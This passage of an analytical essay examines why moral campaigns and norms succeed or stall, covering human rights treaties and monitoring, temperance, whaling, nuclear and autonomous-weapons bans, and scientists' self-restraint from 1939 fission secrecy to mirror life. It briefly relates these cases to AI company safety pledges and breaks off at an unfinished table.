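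The finding that treaties make things worse is weak. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui could not tell whether ratification caused repression or merely failed to stop it. When they allowed for differences between individual years, the estimated effect halved and was no longer statistically significant. The NGO effect survived that test, but the NGO count runs to more than 3,000 organisations, far more than could be working on human rights, so it may mostly measure how open a country is. They still found no sign of improvement after ratification.

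### Stricter monitors

Even that result depends on scores based mainly on reports from Amnesty International and the US State Department. Sikkink warns that effective campaigners can look ineffective, and this applies here because more thorough reporting can hide an improvement in conduct.

In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argues that monitors everywhere have come to look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. In 1999, for example, the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment. The US State Department's report on Guatemala and its section on torture both grew much longer between 1981 and 2001.

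To correct for this, Fariss needed a measure that had not become stricter. He used records of genocide and other mass killings, which researchers revise as new evidence emerges, whereas nobody rescores old annual reports. His statistical model treats both kinds of data as signs of a hidden level of repression. It holds the standard for mass killings fixed and lets the standard for annual reports change from year to year. Its estimates for 1949 to 2010 show repression getting worse until the late 1970s and then easing, while a model that also fixes the standard for annual reports shows little change. The standard for political imprisonment did not change, which makes sense because Amnesty had watched for it from the start.

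The correction also reverses the finding about treaties. Fariss (2017) finds that states that ratify them tend to respect rights more. This correlation doesn't show that ratification improves conduct, since a government that already intends to improve has less reason to avoid a treaty.

The political scientists David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied that the standard may not have changed, and that mass killing may not belong on the same scale as other abuses. The second objection is more damaging, because if governments gave up massacres but kept torturing people in secret, only the record of killings would improve, and Fariss's model would wrongly attribute the gap to stricter monitors. Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, answers that the change is in how monitors write the reports, while his critics looked for it in how academics score them.

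A later test supports him on this. Arnon, Haschke and Park (2022), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, trained software to predict scores from the words of the reports and found that the relationship between the two had shifted over time. They also ran an experiment with the scorers and found no drift in their judgements, so they concluded that the bias enters when monitors gather and report information. Scores that stay flat for a long time are therefore poor evidence of failure. How much conduct improved is still unsettled, because that depends on whether mass killing and everyday torture rise and fall together.

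### Who can use the promise?

Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), finds that ratification led to better practice on average, and explains this by domestic politics rather than foreign pressure. A treaty can put a reform on the government's agenda, give lawyers a text to cite in court, and encourage people to organise. People organise when they value a right and have some chance of winning it. In a stable democracy most people already have the right, and in a stable autocracy they have little chance of winning it. By several measures, the gains were largest in the many countries that were neither.

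Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui report the same pattern in democracies and autocracies, which seems to contradict this. But their model estimated a single effect of treaties across all states, so it could not have shown treaties helping in one kind of country and failing in another.

A human rights treaty may put organised citizens in more danger if they lack effective courts. Conrad and Ritter (2014) point out that treaties can both encourage and discourage repression. Protest gives leaders a reason to repress because it threatens their hold on power, while effective courts make repression riskier by raising the chance of a lawsuit.

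Criminal trials go further, because they hold individual officials responsible. In *The Justice Cascade* (2011), Sikkink traces the spread of the norm that officials can go to prison for abuses they ordered. Greece tried its former military rulers in 1975, and Argentina tried its own in 1985. More countries followed, and in 1998 British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet on a Spanish warrant. Hunjoon Kim and Sikkink (2010) compared 100 countries that had moved towards democracy or emerged from conflict, and found less repression where prosecutors had brought such cases. Trials in one country also seemed to deter abuses in others. Sceptics such as the political scientists Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri argue that trials can provoke people who still have weapons, and that a country able to try its generals may already be safer.

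*International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt 2025) avoids this problem of cause and effect by using a lottery. The UN Human Rights Council reviews every member state in turn, and in 2007 it drew lots to set most of the order. Schmidt compared states under review with states waiting their turn.

| In a given year | States not under review | States under review |
|---|---|---|
| Began trials of officials for abuses | 13.5% | 18.2% |
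| Granted an amnesty to political opponents | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Created a truth commission | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Governments under review seem to have taken steps that looked good while avoiding inquiries that might uncover more. The effects appeared only in the year of the review. Schmidt found no change in torture, political killing or overall respect for rights. The figures for truth commissions rest on 29 cases, and the result for trials weakens under the strictest version of the test. Trials increased where judges had at least moderate power over the executive, as Simmons would expect, while amnesties for opponents increased where leaders could act without the courts.

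Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), ask how companies as well as states move from commitment to compliance. The human rights record suggests that a voluntary pledge by an AI company is only a first step. Critics can quote a pledge to test every model, but signing it does not raise the penalty *f* for breaking it in the earlier payoff calculation. The penalty rises when auditors or employees can show that the company skipped a test and a court, a regulator or a large group of customers is willing to act on the evidence. Even then, Schmidt's results suggest that the company may first make the changes its reviewers can see.

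### Leaving the courts, keeping the treaties

Governments that dislike such pressure can try to remove it. In February 2025 President Trump ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court. That November the United States did not attend the council's review of its human rights record, and only Israel had previously missed its own review. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including UN Women.

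Hungary gave notice in June 2025 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, two months after hosting Israel's prime minister in defiance of the court's arrest warrant. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September that they would leave too. In October Latvia's parliament voted to leave the Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women, but postponed the decision after the president sent the law back.

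Most of these governments turned against bodies that can judge or examine them but stayed in the general human rights treaties. Staying in those treaties causes them less trouble, and some are hard to leave. When North Korea tried to withdraw from the covenant on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN replied that withdrawal would need the consent of every other party.

Leaving a court does not always protect a leader from arrest either. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, but in March 2025 its police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant, over killings committed while the country was still a member. The arrest depended on domestic politics, since the Duterte family had fallen out with the sitting president.

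A quieter method is to weaken the monitors. In August 2025 the State Department published much shorter human rights reports that left out whole categories of abuse. If scores now improve, this may be because monitors are recording less, the opposite of the bias Fariss found. An AI company that regretted a safety pledge could similarly keep the wording but restrict what outsiders can check.

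## Why did other moral campaigns stall?

Human rights campaigners won promises from nearly every government, though many broke them. The campaigns against alcohol, commercial whaling, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons also had devoted supporters, but none won over all the actors whose cooperation it needed.

| Campaign | Demand | Adopters | Missing critical actors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
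| Temperance | End the sale of alcohol | Russia, Iceland, Norway, Finland, the United States and a few others | Wine exporters such as France and Spain, and most drinkers | All five had lifted most of their bans by 1935 |
| Whaling | Stop hunting whales for profit | Most members of the International Whaling Commission | Japan, Norway and Iceland | A moratorium since 1986, with some hunting outside it |
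| Nuclear ban | Give up nuclear weapons | 75 parties to the treaty | All nine nuclear-armed states | In force since 2021, with no warheads given up under it |
| Autonomous weapons | Binding rules on weapons that find and attack targets with little or no human control | About 100 states in favour | The United States, Russia and Israel | Agreement in November 2026 to develop rules, with their legal force undecided |

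### Temperance

Lack of skill is unlikely to explain why temperance failed, since many of its organisers also worked against slavery or for women's suffrage. In New Zealand, Kate Sheppard ran the suffrage campaign from within the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which wanted women to have the vote partly so that they could use it against alcohol. Women won the vote in 1893, but national prohibition never passed. In 1919 a majority of civilian voters supported it, but soldiers' votes defeated it.

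Keck and Sikkink's hypothesis about bodily harm explains this difference badly, because temperance campaigners talked constantly about drunken men who beat their wives and let their children go hungry. Frances Willard, who led the American union, called her programme "home protection". Who had to change may have mattered more. A ban on the slave trade restrained a small number of merchants and shipowners, while a ban on alcohol restrained millions of ordinary people, most of whom had never hit anyone and saw nothing wrong with drinking.

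National bans on alcohol spread for a few years. Russia stopped selling spirits in 1914, and Iceland, Norway, Finland and the United States had bans by 1920. The First World War helped, because governments wanted to save grain and keep soldiers and workers sober. Wine-exporting countries then opposed the bans. Spain threatened to stop buying Icelandic fish, and Iceland legalised wine in 1922.

The American ban on alcohol shows that a law can forbid something many people still accept. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when prohibition began, then rose to 60–70% within several years, while the ban was still in force. The law was supposed to supply the penalty *f* in the earlier payoff calculation, but many of the police officers, jurors and neighbours who would have had to impose it were drinkers themselves.

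### Whaling

The campaign against whaling won its central demand, but the decision did not bind the main whaling states. Governments had set up the International Whaling Commission after the Second World War to manage hunting and conserve whales so that people could keep using them. *The roles of activist NGOs in the development and transformation of IWC* (Sakaguchi, 2013) describes how activist groups turned the commission into a body that prohibits hunting. They began an intense campaign in the early 1970s and won over most Western countries. States with no whaling industry joined the commission, and in 1982 it voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium on commercial whaling.

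Six countries then gave up whaling under the threat of American sanctions. Japan, Norway and Iceland each found a way round the decision. Norway had lodged a formal objection, which exempted it, and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation. Japan hunted under an exemption for scientific research, although in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify.

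*Arrested Development* (Bailey 2008) uses the life-cycle model to explain why the norm against commercial whaling never became established. One reason is that the norm was ambiguous. The 1982 decision set catch limits at zero and promised a scientific review by 1990, so governments could read it as a pause until whale numbers recovered or as a step towards treating whaling as wrong in itself. These readings conflict only once a species is plentiful, when the first would allow whaling to resume.

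Bailey also finds that no community of experts formed in support of the anti-whaling norm. In 1993, for example, Philip Hammond resigned as chair of the International Whaling Commission's scientific committee because the commission's members had ignored the committee's unanimous advice on how to set safe quotas. The whaling ban also conflicted with other strong norms, and the main anti-whaling states lost prestige relative to the whaling states.

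Finally, anti-whaling campaigners failed to persuade the public in the main whaling countries and provoked what Bailey calls a "counter-boomerang". A boomerang campaign needs local activists who want outside help. Where few local people want the change, foreign pressure looks like outsiders telling a country what to eat. Sakaguchi agrees that the campaigners didn't invest in persuading people in those countries, and calls their campaign "a qualified success at best".

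Neither side can now get its way inside the commission. In September 2018 the members rejected Japan's proposal to allow hunting of species that had recovered, as Aitchison reported in *'A big win for whales'* (2018). Japan left the following year, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Common Dreams reported that Japan has since built a new factory ship, and that Danish police arrested the campaigner Paul Watson in Greenland in July 2024 while he was on his way to intercept it.

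Bailey judges that the norm against whaling failed, though whaling itself has declined more than that judgment suggests. Whalers killed more than 50,000 whales a year in the early 1960s, while the three remaining whaling countries have recently killed fewer than a thousand a year in total. But catches had already fallen a long way before 1982 because whalers were running out of large whales, so the campaign explains at most part of the decline.

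### The nuclear ban

Many countries have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but none of them has nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for the text, which bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use such weapons. By November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

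The treaty's parties alone make up 39% of the UN's members, so passing the one-third mark is not enough to start a cascade. In October 2020 the treaty received the fiftieth ratification it needed to enter into force, but only 25 more states joined in the next six years, so that threshold was not a point of critical mass either.

Most parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons gave up very little by joining, because they had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 never to acquire them. The states that would have to give something up have stayed out, including the nuclear-armed states and most of the allies that rely on American weapons for protection. A government that disarmed alone might also leave itself exposed to its rivals.

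The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they never intended to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and they defended nuclear deterrence as a way to keep the peace. This challenges the norm against nuclear weapons more seriously than the American excuses over the land-mine treaty challenged the norm against mines, because the three governments denied that they were doing anything wrong.

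Opposition from great powers doesn't always stop a norm. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, studied the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, which spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed both. Petrova argues that a norm can even take off because great powers oppose it. In these two cases, the early adopters wanted to be seen as leaders, and campaigners praised them for leading more than they shamed the laggards. The nuclear ban also gave smaller states a chance to lead. But its central demand, disarmament, applied to only nine states, whereas many states that joined the land-mine treaty had mines to destroy, so that treaty changed conduct even without the great powers.

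The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration's attack on "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". The parties adopted the declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026). They agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The parties agreed easily on the declaration because the governments that believe in deterrence had not joined the treaty. The last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired that February, and more than 12,000 warheads remained.

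### How advocacy groups choose their causes

The campaign against autonomous weapons nearly failed before any government had to take a position on it. Academics began warning about such weapons in 2004, and for more than seven years the leading humanitarian groups ignored the warnings. When the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked people in those groups about the issue in 2009, they replied that the weapons did not exist yet ("You don't need a norm for science fiction," one said) and that civilians faced more serious threats.

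In a preview of the book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) on the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter described what happened next. In late 2011 the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross raised the ethical problems of autonomous weapons in a speech. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and by mid-May 2013 it had 29 member organisations. As late as the spring of 2011, no such organisation had formally put the issue on its agenda.

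The weapons still did not exist when the groups changed their minds, and the academics had been making the case for years, but the case now had different supporters. Carpenter argues that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. Other groups watch them to learn which issues are serious, and officials and donors listen to them. If they take up an issue, it can spread within months, and if they decline, the public may never hear of it. Carpenter believes the norms against land mines, child soldiers and conflict diamonds all reached the global agenda this way.

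Norm entrepreneurs need organisations as a platform, but those organisations can turn them away, an obstacle the life-cycle model mostly leaves out. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), Carpenter points out that for every weapon banned since the early 1990s, at least one comparable weapon has not been the target of a campaign. One example is depleted uranium ammunition, which activists say has damaged the health of thousands of people and which they opposed long before anyone campaigned against autonomous weapons. The organisations did not simply follow public opinion either, since drones were already well known, as Carpenter notes in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*.

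To find out how gatekeepers decide, Carpenter and colleagues held focus groups with practitioners from powerful organisations, and reported the results in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014). The participants mentioned five kinds of influence:

- the qualities of the person promoting the issue
- the qualities of the organisation that might adopt it
- the wider political situation
- the nature of the issue
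- relations within the network of organisations

When they judged specific proposals, they relied much more consistently on the last two. An organisation might ask whether an issue belongs to its field, whether an ally already works on it, and whether taking it up would damage another campaign. A cause that falls between two fields can therefore fail even if everyone who hears about it agrees that it matters.

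Carpenter also followed three campaigns closely from 2007. One wanted armies to make amends to civilians harmed in lawful operations, one opposed the circumcision of infant boys, and one opposed autonomous weapons. This method avoids much of the bias towards successful norms, because in 2007 nobody knew which campaigns would succeed.

The evidence that gatekeepers' approval caused an issue to rise is weaker. People in focus groups may not know, or may not admit, why their organisation rejected a proposal. Other things also changed between 2009 and 2012. A reader of the blog suggested that public concern about drones had grown, and that campaigners had spare time after winning the treaty on cluster munitions. Carpenter replied that such factors matter, but often because of how people connect one issue with another. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any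 change could count as a change in how issues relate.

In AI research, a major conference, a professional society or an admired laboratory could act as a gatekeeper. A proposed safety norm might then fail to spread because none of them took it up, even if most researchers would have agreed with it.

### Thirteen years of talks

Once the leading groups had joined, governments quickly agreed to discuss autonomous weapons but were slow to act. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, agreed to begin talks in Geneva. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

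On 21 November 2026, the talks finally produced a commitment to develop rules within two years, but negotiators left open whether the rules would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators argued through the night over a few words. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. A diplomat from a country that wanted a new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

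During those 13 years, armed forces began using autonomous weapons, or weapons close to them, in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The states that make these weapons now have more to lose from a ban than they had in 2013, which supports the idea that a ban is easier to obtain before a weapon exists. The campaign started early enough to use this advantage, but the consensus rule let a few governments wait until it was gone.

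### Which explanations fit?

Five explanations for failure are common, and each fits some of the four campaigns better than others.

| Explanation | Temperance | Whaling | Nuclear ban | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm too diffuse or distant | No, violence at home was visible | Partly, since the victims are animals | Partly, since nobody has used the weapons in war since 1945 | Yes at first, less so now |
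| High cost to powerful actors | Partly, through lost taxes and profits | No, the industry is small | Yes | Yes |
| Weak organisational support | No | No | No | Yes, until 2012 |
| Vague demand | Partly, since some wanted moderation and others a ban | Yes | No | Yes, states disagree about how much human control is enough |
| Organised resistance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Organised resistance is the only explanation that fits all four stalled campaigns, but successful campaigns faced it too. The West India planters resisted abolition for twenty years and lost. Resistance seems to matter most when the rules let opponents exempt themselves or block agreement. The whaling states could lodge an objection or leave, the nuclear-armed states could decline to sign, and any party to the Geneva talks could refuse its consent.

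How much powerful actors stood to lose explains the two weapons campaigns well, but it can't explain why Japan, a rich country in which few people eat whale meat regularly, accepted decades of diplomatic trouble to protect a tiny industry. Bailey's counter-boomerang explains that case better. Once foreigners had made whaling a test of national independence, giving it up meant failing that test as well as losing the meat.

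Clear wording and strong organisation help less than the earlier hypotheses suggest. The nuclear ban is clear, and its campaigners won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, but the nuclear-armed states did not accept it. The remoteness of a harm is also a weak explanation. Leading groups campaigned against autonomous weapons while these were still hypothetical, but passed over depleted uranium, which armies had already used. Keck and Sikkink could answer that scientists dispute how much harm depleted uranium does, so the causal chain from weapon to injury is not short.

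All four campaigns had most success with people who had little to give up. Western publics that ate no whale meat opposed whaling, and governments without nuclear weapons banned them. Temperance also persuaded many drinkers to pledge to stop, but it relied on the law to restrain the rest. Each campaign could therefore gain many adopters without changing the conduct it targeted. These four cases were chosen because they stalled, so they can't show how often this happens. The British abolitionists also began by winning over people with little to give up, but Parliament and the navy could impose the abolitionists' norm on those who resisted it.

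### Campaigns that moved again

Some of these campaigns made progress after seeming stalled for long periods, usually because supporters changed their demand, their allies or the forum where governments made the decision.

The norm against alcohol returned in a narrower form. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against drinking suddenly grew stronger when people learned about fetal alcohol syndrome, the damage that drinking in pregnancy can do to a child. People in many countries have also come to see drunk driving as disgraceful. Both norms forbid drinking only where it endangers someone else, so most drinkers can accept them without giving up alcohol as temperance campaigners had asked.

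The campaign against autonomous weapons advanced when the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch used their standing to support an argument that academics had already made. The campaign to ban nuclear weapons advanced when its supporters changed forum. The UN's main body for negotiating disarmament treaties works by consensus and has not produced one since 1996. Supporters of a ban took the question to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text, and had a treaty in 2017, within a year of the vote to start negotiations. Land-mine campaigners had likewise left the Geneva convention that now handles autonomous weapons.

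Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for talks on autonomous weapons outside the convention as well. A majority could then agree on binding rules without waiting for Russia or the United States, but neither country would have to accept them. If AI laboratories agreed to slow development without two of the leading laboratories, their agreement would have the same weakness as the nuclear ban, because it would not restrain the developers they were most worried about.

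## When have scientists restrained their own research?

Most of the campaigners described so far wanted other people to change. Scientists who restrain their own research give up their own results, credit or plans, which is closer to what AI researchers would have to do under safety norms. Physicists tried to restrain their work on nuclear fission in 1939, and biologists have since tried three times, with gene splicing, inherited changes to human DNA, and mirror-image organisms. In a fifth case, researchers, mostly psychologists and other social scientists, have tried to give up convenient habits in reporting research.

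### Fission, 1939–40

The physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 1935 he proposed that scientists working on chain reactions share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists were unenthusiastic, according to Weart's history *Scientists with a secret* (1976). They thought, correctly at the time, that Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, and they suspected he wanted money, since he had patented it.

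News of fission reached New York in January 1939. If a uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons when it splits, those neutrons can split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they agreed to stop. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot's group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

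In mid-March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority at Columbia, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing their papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a scheme to other laboratories. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a group in Washington, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted it would work. The scheme was a conditional commitment, in which each party promises to act only if the others do, so it depended on Joliot.

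Joliot's group refused to join the pact in early April. Its members believed in the international fellowship of science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared that rivals would publish first, which could cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community were promoting the pact, and Weart suggests they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. A science news service had also wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the French result, so the result no longer seemed secret. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, mentions only an earlier publication as Joliot's apparent reason.

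The groups in Paris and at Columbia were the only two then doing this kind of experiment, so one refusal was enough to end the scheme. The Paris group published its estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission on 22 April. The estimate led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support research on uranium.

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out that September, but those in the neutral United States kept publishing. Szilard held back a paper of his own on reactors. He also suggested paying young physicists who did the same, because a physicist without a reputation gave up more by not publishing. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the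 figure, but he withheld it after a senior colleague, George Pegram, also asked. German physicists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough of the alternative, deuterium.

American secrecy became nearly complete only after two Berkeley physicists published a step towards making plutonium in June 1940, without seeing its connection to fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just persuaded a committee of the National Research Council to consider censorship. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject, without government involvement. By then France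 was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

These physicists withheld their results but continued the research, and several went on to build the bomb. Their secrecy was easier to accept than restraint that would have left them behind, because it protected a lead over an enemy. But Soviet physicists noticed that well-known names had vanished from the journals and concluded that the Americans had a project.

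### Asilomar, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg postponed one such experiment in 1971 after a colleague warned that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group that included James Watson, and in July they published a letter asking all biologists to pause some of this work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so the phrase can only mean that no violation came to light.

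The pause covered only experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, as Time's *Doomsday* reported. In February 1975, only seven months after the letter, 134 scientists by Time's count met at Asilomar in California with a few lawyers and 18 reporters. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that became stricter as the risk increased, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed restrictions. The lawyers warned the scientists that they might be liable for accidents, which probably helped persuade some of the doubters.

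It is hard to count how many biologists could have broken the pause. Katja Grace notes in a case study of the Asilomar conference that the technique was only a few years old and progressing quickly. Many of the leading molecular biologists attended, and biologists may have kept the pause for seven months just by watching one another.

After that, funders took over enforcement. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its 1976 guidelines on the Asilomar statement, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Scientists who ignored the NIH guidelines could lose NIH funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his grants. The agency had begun to relax its rules in 1978, as evidence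 grew that the risks were smaller than Berg's group had feared.

The guidelines did not bind companies, although many said they would follow them. Commercial interest began early. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces both the safety alarm and entrepreneurs' hopes to the same experiment, which put animal genes into bacteria. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

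Critics argue that Asilomar served the scientists' wish to regulate themselves. The organisers treated the problem as one of laboratory safety, which scientists were best qualified to solve, and largely kept biological weapons, ethics and commerce off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" and "making it in private". Berg's own view gives the critics some support. He said the conference's most important lesson was that scientists "were capable of self-governance", according to California Curated's *Genetic Guardians*. When Congress considered laws on recombinant DNA in 1977, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed.

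The scientists' defenders can reply that they raised the alarm about their own work before outsiders had noticed a danger, and that they let reporters watch them argue. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) studied how the first NIH guidelines came about and concluded in *Self-Regulation of Science* that effective self-regulation is feasible. Scientists who want to avoid legislation can still show real restraint, and that motive may even strengthen it, because one reckless laboratory could lead to the laws that all the others feared. But the critics are right that the precedent is limited, because biologists accepted a few months' delay and some inconvenience, for hazards they could reduce by technical means, and most of them were able to resume their research.

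### Inherited changes to human DNA

Editing the DNA of an embryo changes the cells that will become eggs or sperm, so descendants can inherit the change. In December 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some advised him against going ahead, but none warned the public. Most of them seem to have agreed with the norm but been unwilling to face the consequences of enforcing it against a colleague.

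After the announcement, scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. This blame meets Finnemore and Sikkink's test for whether a norm exists, but the norm had failed to prevent the first serious attempt to break it.

The norm is also weaker than it looks because most of its supporters say "not yet" rather than "never", so each technical improvement removes part of their reason for waiting. The organisers of the most recent summit, in 2023, said that the technique had not been shown to be safe and effective, and that public debate had not concluded. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped organise all three summits, told the magazine Undark that the science was "definitely getting there" (*Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026).

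In June 2026, scientists at Columbia University reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, and critics feared the work would encourage clinical use (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). The Columbia group itself called clinical use "premature" (quoted in Scientific American, *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*).

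Medicine loses little if scientists refrain from starting pregnancies with edited embryos, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples certain to pass on one of 19 disorders to every embryo. The market could be much larger if parents also want taller or cleverer children. At a conference in Berkeley in 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, argued that enhancement is the only real use of embryo editing. Berry thought a well-funded group could start pregnancies abroad within 12 to 24 months, whereas three gene-therapy organisations estimated that research on the risks would take much more than a decade.

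At least three start-ups were exploring embryo editing in 2025. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one founder started another company, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

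The three gene-therapy organisations responded in May 2025 by calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing commercial efforts to normalise the practice. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) also argues for waiting at least ten years. The organisations' members mostly develop treatments for existing patients, so they would give up little under a moratorium, and another scandal could harm them.

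Few laboratories edit human embryos, but the equipment is cheap and fertility clinics are common, so a single determined company could break the norm. In the United States the main obstacle is a passage of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its spending bills every year for about a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that use edited embryos. The Broad Institute, which licenses newer editing tools, also forbids licensees to use them for inherited changes. The first rule applies only in the United States, and the second binds only the institute's licensees. Preventive, another of the start-ups, has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, though Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States.

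### Mirror life

Biologists have tried to act much earlier on mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and viruses and many antibiotics might fail to kill it, so it could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. Nobody can make one yet, and experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

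In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, Smith (2025) recalled that scientists had published a warning in 1992 and that a magazine had repeated the concern in 2010. Funders still supported the research. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that aimed to build mirror cells, and that agencies in China and Europe supported related work.

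The later warning had different backers. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, took his concerns to biosecurity specialists at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder (Zimmer, *New York Times*, 2024). In December 2024, 38 researchers (*Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*, Axios, 2024) published an article in *Science* together with a 299-page technical report. They said that mirror bacteria should not be created without strong evidence that they were safe, and asked funders not to support attempts to make them.

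The signatories included the people best placed to do the work, among them the synthetic biologists John Glass and Kate Adamala and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak. Several had seen mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, where Glass works. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and told Zimmer that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool".

They gave up an ambition, and perhaps future grants, but not their careers. In *Risks of mirror bacteria*, the J. Craig Venter Institute describes interest in mirror bacteria as academic and says that chemists can already make the mirror molecules that medicine might need. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that studies such molecules, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that the molecules are useful and fairly safe, while the bacteria are dangerous and of little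 use.

Since the warning, institutions have mostly issued guidance and recommendations.

| Date | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
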